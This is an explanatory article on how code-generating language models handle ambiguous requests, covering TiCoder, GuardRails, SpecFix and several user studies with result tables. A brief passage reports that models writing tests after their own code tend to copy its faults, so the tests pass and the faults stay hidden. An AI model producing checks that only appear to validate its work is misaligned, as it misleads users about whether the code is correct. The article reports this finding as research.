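The size of the alphabet matters a great deal. With all 26 letters, only 5,850 of the roughly 309 million ordered pairs of three-letter strings separate the readings, or about one in 53,000. A program that tries random letters could run for a long time without finding one. This program tries all 64 pairs over a and b, prints the 18 useful ones and finds "aab" and "abb" first:

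```python
from itertools import product

words = ["".join(w) for w in product("ab", repeat=3)]
for s0, s1 in product(words, repeat=2):
    if (sorted(s0) == sorted(s1)) != (set(s0) == set(s1)):
        print(s0, s1)
```

### From rival programs to a test

A system that uses distinguishing inputs goes through these steps:

1. The model writes several programs for the request.
2. The system runs them on many inputs and looks for one that splits them, as in the clustering of programs described earlier.
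3. It shows the user that input and asks for the right output, or shows an output and asks whether it is right.
4. It keeps the answer as a test.
5. It discards every program that fails the test, and repeats the process if the remaining programs still disagree.

The test remains useful after the conversation. If someone later replaces `sorted` with `set` to make the function faster, the test for "aab" and "abb" will fail and reveal the change in behaviour.

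### TiCoder

TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research and two universities, follows this procedure with tests written by a language model. It runs every test on every program and prefers the tests that divide the programs most evenly. If P programs pass a test and F fail it, the test's score is

score = min(P, F) / max(P, F)

In the invented sample of seven letter-set functions and three anagram functions, the test that "aab" and "abb" return True scores 3/7, or about 0.43. The test that "listen" and "silent" return True scores 0 because all ten programs pass it. A test that split the programs evenly would score 1, and either answer from the user would remove half of them.

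In one version of TiCoder, the user says only whether a proposed test is right. In the other, the user also supplies the correct output when the test is wrong. The two versions give the same information for a function that returns True or False, since rejecting True means choosing False, but the difference matters for functions with more possible outputs.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a TiCoder exchange that resembles our example. The user asks for the shared elements of two lists, and TiCoder proposes a test whose expected output for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] is [2, 2]. When the user rejects the test, TiCoder removes the programs that keep duplicates, so the user has chosen a set over a multiset without using either word.

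#### The study with 15 programmers

Fifteen programmers each had to identify the correct program for three tasks, with different help each time. Each task had five programs, one correct and four with errors made by GPT-3.5. The programmers saw the programs alone, judged two tests first, or supplied the outputs for two inputs first. In the last two cases, the system then hid the programs that contradicted their answers.

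| | Programs alone | Judging tests | Supplying outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct evaluations | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Average time | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |

Judging tests significantly improved correctness, while the improvement from supplying outputs could have been due to chance. Both reduced the mental load participants reported, and neither significantly affected the time they took. Lahiri calls the participants professional developers, but Fakhoury and colleagues list nine of the 15 as working in academia.

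The study is good evidence that the right test makes faulty code easier to recognize. It is weaker evidence about ambiguous requests, because the participants had clear task descriptions and could ask the interviewer about them. Fakhoury and colleagues also chose tests that each exposed one or two of the faulty programs. A system that must find its own tests will sometimes choose less useful ones.

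#### Results with simulated users

For a larger experiment, Fakhoury and colleagues replaced the user with the benchmark's own solution, which always gives the right answer. Each model wrote 100 programs and 50 tests per task. These are some of the results on 427 MBPP problems, as the percentage of tasks for which TiCoder's top-ranked program was correct:

| | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-3.5-turbo | CodeGen-6B |
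|---|---|---|---|
| One program, no answers | 69.8 | 61.9 | 14.9 |
| After one yes-or-no answer | 80.7 | 75.1 | 28.6 |
| After five yes-or-no answers | 83.1 | 79.0 | 53.7 |
| After five answers with outputs | 85.7 | 81.8 | 66.6 |
| At least one of the 100 programs correct | 86.9 | 84.8 | 69.6 |

For the two stronger models, most of the gain came from the first answer. The last row is an upper limit, because TiCoder only selects among programs the model has already written.

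The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 45.97 percentage points within five interactions, but the published gains for all seven models on MBPP and HumanEval average 33.5 points. Even that is an upper bound for real users, because they make mistakes. The figures also combine two benefits, since a test can remove either a program based on a wrong reading of the request or one with an ordinary bug.

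The model's own guess at the expected output is often wrong. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), an earlier paper on TiCoder, reports that the first proposed test agreed with the intended behaviour for 61% of MBPP problems and 73% of HumanEval problems. Wrong guesses are tolerable when the user checks the test, since rejecting it also removes programs, but they would be a serious problem if the system accepted its own tests.

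### GuardRails

GuardRails (Pawagi and Kumar, 2023), an extension for a popular code editor, starts with several programs from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and adds mutants, which are copies with small changes to the code. It runs all of them on generated inputs and records any input that causes a crash. It then discards programs that fail the examples already in the description, compares the rest in pairs and simplifies each input on which two of them differ. GuardRails leaves the output blank for the programmer to fill in.

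For a request to return the first non-zero value in a list, this approach finds two inputs: an empty list, and a list containing only "not a number", a special value that Python treats as non-zero. Copilot's chat feature, asked to write tests for the same function, found the problem with lists that have no non-zero value, but it filled in an expected output without saying this was an assumption.

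Pawagi and Kumar compared the two tools on 15 functions, each with one to three known types of ambiguous input. Given only a function's name and argument types, GuardRails found 69% of the types of ambiguous input and Copilot Chat found 49%. With a description and several examples, they found 93% and 68%. GuardRails did better on six functions, worse on two and about equally well on seven. These are the best results from five runs, so a single run of either tool is likely to find fewer.

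The examples in this test were deliberately chosen to exclude the ambiguous inputs, yet they still helped. Pawagi and Kumar included the longer sets of examples because they had noticed that these led models to write more varied programs.

### Ambiguity Resolution with Human Feedback

In *Ambiguity Resolution with Human Feedback for Code Writing Tasks*, Nandan and Kumar (2025) use the user's answers to correct one program instead of choosing among several. In their system, Alibaba's model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B writes a program and a set of inputs, and a separate tool adds unusual cases. The user sees what the program returns for each input and corrects any wrong outputs. The model then revises the program to match the corrections.

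They tested the system on six small tasks with between two and sixteen reasonable readings each. For every run they fixed one reading as the target and checked whether the inputs separated it from the others:

| Task | Readings | Other readings separated from the target | Final program correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of the smallest digit | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Minimum frequency | 3 | 100% | 93% |
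| Number of digits | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| Integers between a and b | 16 | over 99% | 95% |
| Smallest even value | 16 | 98% | 61% |
| First vowel | 16 | 94% | 0% |

The digit-counting task has the same ambiguity as our request, since 1223 has four digits if repeats count and three if they don't. When the target was the number of distinct digits, the inputs always distinguished the two counts, and the corrected outputs contradicted the ordinary count. In all 25 runs, the model still wrote a program that returned the ordinary count. TiCoder would have discarded that program because it runs each program against the user's answer and doesn't rely on the model to follow it.

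The first-vowel result shows that a good average can hide failure on a single request. The target reading was the first vowel in the order a, e, i, o, u. In 88 of 100 runs, the inputs did not separate it from another reading, which was always the first vowel to appear in the word. The system returned a program for that other reading in 95 runs, so in at least seven runs the model followed the wrong reading even though the inputs had separated the two.

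### Students who have to find the missing details

All these systems propose the input, which may be the hardest part. In Probeable Problems, a type of programming exercise, students choose the inputs themselves. The description deliberately omits some details, and students can submit any input, called a probe, to see the correct output.

In *Probeable Problems for Beginner-level Programming-with-AI Contests*, Pawagi and Kumar (2024) gave five such problems to 67 computing students in 26 teams. The teams had 90 minutes and could use AI tools. On average, their programs handled 3.88 of the 19 missing details, or about 20%. Pawagi and Kumar concluded that the problems were too hard for the time available.

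One problem asked for the least frequent number in a list without saying how to break ties. The intended answer was the smallest of the tied numbers. For the list [0, 1], 93% of the programs returned the right answer, but only 54% did for [1, 0]. A program that returns the first of the tied numbers gets [0, 1] right by coincidence. A student who tests [0, 1] therefore can't tell from the result which rule the program follows, much like a programmer who tests "listen" and "silent".

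A much larger study suggests that students can learn to probe. In *Probing the Unknown*, Denny, Kumar and colleagues (2025) set three of these problems in a first-year course at the University of Auckland, where 1,028 students submitted 44,068 probes. Probes carried no penalty, while each incorrect program carried a small one. On each problem, more than half of the students who went on to fail the course wrote code before probing. Among students who earned an A, 5.1% did so on the first problem and 2.4% on the third.

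Between 87% and 94% of the attempts that Denny and colleagues analysed ended in a correct program. The grading software showed students the first input on which their program failed, whereas the contest's checker reported only the number of tests passed, so the students didn't necessarily find all the missing details by probing. Good students may probe more because they are more diligent, so the study can't show that probing improved their grades.

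In their comments, 436 students described the problems as difficult or frustrating and 312 preferred ordinary exercises, although 348 appreciated the similarity to real programming. A person who asks a model for a two-line function will probably have even less patience for finding unclear cases, which is a good reason for the system to propose them.

### Wrong answers

A user who answers wrongly can rule out every correct program. In the TiCoder study, one task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. Judging an output is easier than producing one, though Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted a proposed 3.

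The risk is greatest when an answer contradicts a strong expectation. Suppose 95% of users want anagrams and 10% of answers about "aab" and "abb" are mistaken. (Both figures are invented.) If a user answers True, the chance that this user really wants letter sets is

0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%

The user's answer is more likely to be a slip than a real preference, so the model should show a second pair, such as "loop" and "plop", before it discards the anagram functions. Letting the user answer "not sure" also helps, because a forced guess looks the same as a considered answer.

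In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that users shouldn't have to supply outputs for specific inputs. Their tool, Socrates, describes a situation in words and offers several possible behaviours to choose from. In a study, 18 participants answered these questions 38% more accurately than questions about specific inputs. The tasks involved tables, nested data and photographs, where working out an output by hand is tedious. The advantage is probably much smaller when the input is two three-letter words.

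### Readings that remain after an answer

One answer about "aab" and "abb" settles whether counts matter only if the anagram and letter-set readings are the only candidates. Two less likely readings give the same answers for this pair:

| Pair | Anagrams | Same letter set | Identical words | At least one shared letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "aab", "abb" | False | True | False | True |
| "ab", "ba" | True | True | False | True |
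| "ab", "ac" | False | False | False | True |

If the user answers False, asking about "ab" and "ba" would show whether they mean anagrams or identical words. If the user answers True, asking about "ab" and "ac" would show whether the words must have the same set of letters or only one letter in common. Since each answer is either True or False, n answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ readings. The choices about counts, capitals, spaces and accents result in sixteen programs, so distinguishing them all takes at least four answers.

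Testing two choices with one pair of words saves a question but can make the answer harder to interpret. If a user answers False for "Aab" and "abb", the reason could be the capital letter or the number of a's. Each pair should differ in only one respect that the user might care about.

Barnaby and colleagues also tested older methods that choose questions from a fixed collection of inputs and stop when the remaining programs agree on all of them. Even when every question was answered correctly, these methods returned a wrong program for about a quarter of the tasks with tables and nested data, mostly because the remaining programs still differed on inputs outside the collection.

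### Inputs from the same model

A model that overlooks the letter-set reading when it writes code may also overlook it when it writes tests. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that models often repeat a program's faults in the tests they write for it, so the tests pass and the faults stay hidden. Tests written after faulty code were significantly worse at detecting faults than tests written independently. Writing the tests first keeps the model from copying the code's faults into them, but a misreading of the request can still affect both.

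The search over all 64 pairs doesn't need the model to supply inputs, but it still needs two programs whose outputs differ, so it can't help after a semantic collapse. GuardRails' mutants add some variety, but mutation tools mostly swap operators and constants, which is unlikely to turn `sorted` into `set`. Developers could instead keep a short list of input pairs for words such as "same" and "duplicate", and have the system show what its program returns for "aab" and "abb" even when all the programs give the same results.

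## Rewriting the request so that one reading is left

A person who knows which program they want can usually exclude the other one before a model writes any code. To make the request about two words clear, they can name the relation, say what to ignore and add an example on which the two readings give different results. These versions do all of that:

| Reading | Request |
|---|---|
| Anagram | Check if two words are anagrams. Ignore the order of the letters, but each letter must occur equally often in both words. For example, "aab" and "abb" should return False. |
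| Letter set | Check if two words use the same set of letters. Ignore the order of the letters and how often each one occurs. For example, "aab" and "abb" should return True. |

These parts overlap, but each covers a gap in the others. Some people don't count a word as an anagram of itself, but the sentence about equal numbers makes clear that "pool" matches "pool". "Ignore the order" would be useless on its own, because both programs ignore order. The example alone would leave other readings open, such as requiring identical words.

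A request also needs more than an example, because models sometimes write programs that contradict the example. DeepSeek-V3 did this when asked to remove "repeating" connections from a graph. The example gave (2, 3) as the output for (1, 2), (2, 3), (2, 1), where points 1 and 2 are connected twice, but all 20 programs the model wrote also kept (1, 2). Jia and colleagues report that it wrote only correct programs once the request also said "Only keep connections that appear exactly once in the input."

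### How SpecFix finds a new wording

That sentence came from SpecFix, a tool that rewrites unclear requests without help from the user. Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation*, base it on the observation that models are bad at improving a request directly. To do so, a model would have to predict how a change of wording affects the programs it writes. SpecFix looks at the programs first and changes the wording afterwards:

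1. The model writes 20 programs and a set of test inputs. SpecFix runs the programs and groups those with identical outputs into semantic clusters.
2. The model picks out the examples in the request, and SpecFix measures how many of them each cluster satisfies.
3. If at least one cluster satisfies every example, SpecFix selects the largest such cluster and rejects the rest. If none does, the model repairs a program from the largest cluster, using the example's expected output and the program's actual output. The repaired program becomes the selected one and the original becomes the rejected one.
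4. The model receives the request, the selected and rejected programs, and their outputs. It has to identify the words that allow both behaviours and revise the request concisely so that it fits only the selected one.
5. SpecFix samples 20 programs for the new wording and checks whether they agree better with the examples and with one another. It repeats the process up to three times.

The measure in the second step is example consistency. For a program P and a request with m examples, each with an input xᵢ and an expected output yᵢ, it is the share of examples that P gets right:

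EC(P) = (number of examples with P(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / m

For the whole sample, SpecFix averages this over the clusters, weighted by their shares. Take the invented split of seven letter-set functions and three anagram functions for HumanEval/54. The letter-set functions satisfy all six sample calls and the anagram functions satisfy three, so the sample's example consistency is

0.7 × 6/6 + 0.3 × 3/6 = 0.85

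SpecFix would select the letter-set cluster here, even if only one of the 20 programs compared letter sets. With the request to "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels", the cluster that satisfied the examples contained two programs. SpecFix selected it and split the request into two sentences, the second beginning with "Additionally". After that, all of DeepSeek-V3's programs were correct.

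In SpecFix's version of HumanEval/54, the task is to check whether the two words contain "exactly the same set of characters, regardless of the frequency or order". This wording specifies both the relation to test and the differences to ignore. The description grew from eight words to twenty, and the sample calls remain below it.

The rule for accepting a new wording must be looser than the published algorithm's, which requires semantic entropy (how much the programs disagree) to fall and example consistency to rise. Applied strictly, the published rule would have rejected the new sentence about connections, because the original programs' entropy was already zero and could not fall.

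#### When the example is the only clue

SpecFix always sides with the example, which can be risky. One task asks for the surface area of a square pyramid, given its base edge and "height", and has the example that 3 and 4 should return 33. All 20 of DeepSeek-V3's programs took 4 as the vertical height. The sloping faces then have a height of √(1.5² + 4²) ≈ 4.27, and the surface area is about 34.6. The expected answer follows only if 4 is the slant height, measured along a face:

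3² + 2 × 3 × 4 = 33

SpecFix repaired a program by removing the line that calculated the slant height, then changed "height" to "slant height" in the request. All the new programs passed. But most people would take "height" to mean the vertical height, so the task's author may have made a mistake in the example. A user should therefore see the new wording before a program depends on it.

### What the rewriting gains

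Jia and colleagues tested SpecFix with four 2024 models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B) on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and 175 recent problems from LiveCodeBench. They report that SpecFix changed 43.58% of the descriptions and raised pass@1 on those by 30.9%. Across all descriptions, pass@1 rose by 4.09 percentage points.

The 30.9% is a relative gain. On the changed descriptions, pass@1 rose from about 37% to 48%, averaged over the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. The reported overall gain may be slightly too high, because the twelve gains in the main results table average 3.7 points.

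This table compares SpecFix with two other ways to rewrite a request automatically, using averages over the four models in Jia and colleagues' results:

| | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1, original description | 84% | 78% | 32% |
| Pass@1, model adopts the likeliest reading | 82% | 77% | 31% |
| Pass@1, model answers its own clarifying questions | 84% | 78% | 32% |
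| Pass@1, SpecFix | 89% | 81% | 36% |
| Descriptions that SpecFix changed | 29% | 25% | 77% |

In the second row, the model classified each description as ambiguous or not and rewrote the ambiguous ones to fit the most likely interpretation. This lowered pass@1 in eleven of the twelve combinations. GPT-4o rewrote 82.5% of the MBPP+ descriptions, and its pass@1 fell by about two points. Asking a model to "make this request clearer" is therefore a poor substitute for deciding what the request should mean.

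The last row doesn't show how many descriptions were ambiguous. SpecFix changed most on LiveCodeBench, where the problems are hard and a model's programs often disagree because some of them contain bugs. Many changes also had no effect. In the first version of the paper, which covers three models on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, pass@1 rose on about a third of the changed descriptions, fell on about a tenth, and stayed the same on the rest.

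None of the comparison methods discards every program that fails an example, the way TiCoder discards programs that conflict with a user's answers. Doing so would take less computation than rewriting the request and would probably achieve part of the same gain. But it couldn't have helped with the connections or the pyramid, because none of the 20 programs passed. A rewritten request is also easier for a person to check than a program, and other people and models can use it later.

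Descriptions rewritten for one model improved other models' scores by 10.48% on average, which suggests that many of the faults were in the wording rather than in one model. But GPT-4o-mini's versions of 125 MBPP+ descriptions raised its own pass@1 from 44% to 52% and lowered the other three models' scores by three to six points.

### Requests without examples

If a request has no examples, SpecFix can only use agreement among the programs, so it favours the largest cluster. Suppose, for illustration, that a model responds to "check if two words have the same characters" with 14 anagram checkers and six letter-set functions. SpecFix would select the anagram checkers and reword the request to ask for anagrams. The next 20 programs would all be anagram checkers, and the entropy would fall from 0.88 bits to zero.

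By SpecFix's measure this is a success, but nobody has learned anything about what the user wants. Let f be the share of the model's programs that follow its favourite reading, and a the share of users who want that reading. If there are two readings and every program correctly implements one of them, the chance that a user gets the right program is

before rewriting: f × a + (1 − f) × (1 − a)
after rewriting: a
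change: (1 − f) × (2a − 1)

Rewriting raises the average success rate if more than half of the users share the model's preference. With f = 0.7, the rate rises from 62% to 80% if 80% of users want anagrams, and falls from 46% to 40% if only 40% do. In both cases, users who want to compare letter sets lose the 30% chance of success they had before. They also get no warning, because a system such as ClarifyGPT no longer finds any disagreement to ask about.

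The published results cover almost no requests without examples. In HumanEval+, 161 of the 164 descriptions have at least one example, and every description in MBPP+ has one. But Jia and colleagues also ran SpecFix with each of its two aims separately, using GPT-4o on HumanEval+. Reducing entropy alone raised pass@1 by 0.9%, improving example consistency alone raised it by 4.2%, and doing both raised it by 6.8%, from 82.0% to 87.6%. Most of the benefit therefore depends on information the user already supplied in the examples.

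An example that both readings satisfy, such as "listen" and "silent", doesn't help SpecFix choose between them. Both clusters then have an example consistency of 1, so SpecFix selects the larger one, as it does when the request has no example.

In larger software projects, code changes and test scripts can take the place of examples. *REAgent* (2026) describes a system that writes a requirement for a reported software issue and compares it with the corresponding code changes and test scripts. An agent treats inconsistencies as signs of ambiguous wording, and the system revises the requirement. But if the same misreading has shaped all three, they will be consistent and the ambiguity will go unnoticed.

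The safest way to use an automatic rewording is to show it to the user before the model writes the final program, so that the user can correct a wrong assumption. For example, "Check if two words are anagrams" is short enough that someone who wanted to compare sets of letters will see at once that it is wrong.

### Repetition in longer descriptions

A detail matters less to a model if the rest of the description implies it. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, altered the 164 HumanEval tasks and 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems in three ways. One version lacked a single requirement, another used vaguer words and names, and a third had typing and formatting errors. Ten models wrote one program per description. Eight were open models with between 6.7 and 34 billion parameters, and the other two were GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. These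 are the average changes in pass@1, in percentage points:

| Alteration | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One requirement deleted | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Vaguer words and names | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Typing and formatting errors | −1.5 | −0.4 |

Akli and colleagues attribute the difference to repetition. HumanEval descriptions are short docstrings, averaging 231 characters. LiveCodeBench problems have longer descriptions, limits, input and output formats, and several samples with explanations, and these parts repeat some of the same information.

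One LiveCodeBench problem asks for the smallest sum of n "distinct positive integers", no two of which add up to k. The shortened version leaves out "distinct positive", but a sample still gives the answer 18 for n = 5 and k = 4. A careful reader can recover both words from that number. If the integers could repeat, five ones would give a sum of 5, and if they could be negative, there would be no smallest sum.

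The benchmarks do differ, but probably by less than the table suggests. The models solved only 7% to 53% of the original LiveCodeBench problems, so many of their scores could not fall far. When a requirement was missing, GPT-5-mini, the best model on both benchmarks, solved about 10% fewer problems on HumanEval (86.6% instead of 96.3%) and about 8% fewer on LiveCodeBench (48.5% instead of 52.5%). Claude Sonnet 4 fits the explanation better, since it solved 10% fewer on HumanEval and 3% fewer on LiveCodeBench. The two benchmarks also had different kinds of deletions. Some of those on LiveCodeBench removed only an upper limit on the input, which usually doesn't change the correct output.

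#### Can a vaguer request be better?

The average change on LiveCodeBench is small because gains and losses nearly cancel out. With vaguer wording, a model solved on average 41 problems that it had failed before and failed 43 that it had solved. One of the newly solved problems is to find the shortest route through all the cities in a road network. The correct answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the longest path between two cities. A model subtracted the longest single road instead, until Akli and colleagues deleted a line stating that no road is longer than 10⁹. They think that this line and a warning about overflow (numbers too large for the computer to store) had led the model to a familiar but unsuitable shortcut.

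Akli and colleagues counted 69 problems on which at least two models did better with vaguer wording, and 27 on which at least two did better after some of the wording was deleted. On 47 of these 96 problems, no model did worse. The researchers conclude that the original wording systematically misled the models.

Chance could explain most of this pattern. If each model's improvements had been spread randomly across the problems, about 58 problems would have improved for two or more models when the wording was vaguer, and about 31 after a deletion. The published totals also imply that typing and formatting errors changed 634 results from pass to fail or the reverse, almost as many as the 681 changed by deletions, although a typing error removes no misleading information. Some individual explanations may still be right. Akli and colleagues call their study exploratory and say that only controlled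 experiments can confirm the causes, so the study gives no good reason to make a request vague on purpose.

### How much to write

These results are a reason to repeat the details that decide the output, which doesn't require a long request. In Orchid, Yang and colleagues' benchmark, the ambiguous versions of HumanEval tasks are on average only 3% shorter than the clear ones, and those of BigCodeBench tasks are less than 1% shorter. The clear versions are clear mostly because of their wording. In the request about two words, "anagrams" is shorter than "have the same characters".

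Extra text can also make a request longer without improving the code. With GPT-4o, SpecFix made the MBPP+ descriptions it changed more than three times as long on average. The version in which the model answered its own clarifying questions made them nearly seven times as long and didn't improve the programs. One sentence that states the rule and one example that tests it are enough for a function this small. Capitals, spaces and accents need to be mentioned only if the words will contain them.

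The function's name can also state the rule. When Akli and colleagues reworded the HumanEval docstrings but kept the function names, Claude Sonnet 4's pass@1 hardly changed (95.7% before and 96.3% after). When they changed the names as well, it fell to 89.0%. Part of that drop may have occurred because the familiar names helped the model recall benchmark tasks from its training. Still, `is_anagram` or `same_letter_set` is clearer than `same_chars`, both for a model and for a later programmer.

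Every statement of the same requirement also has to stay consistent. If someone changes the anagram request to ask for letter sets but forgets to update the example, the new sentence requires True for "aab" and "abb", while the example still requires False. SpecFix would follow the example and rewrite the sentence the user had just corrected.
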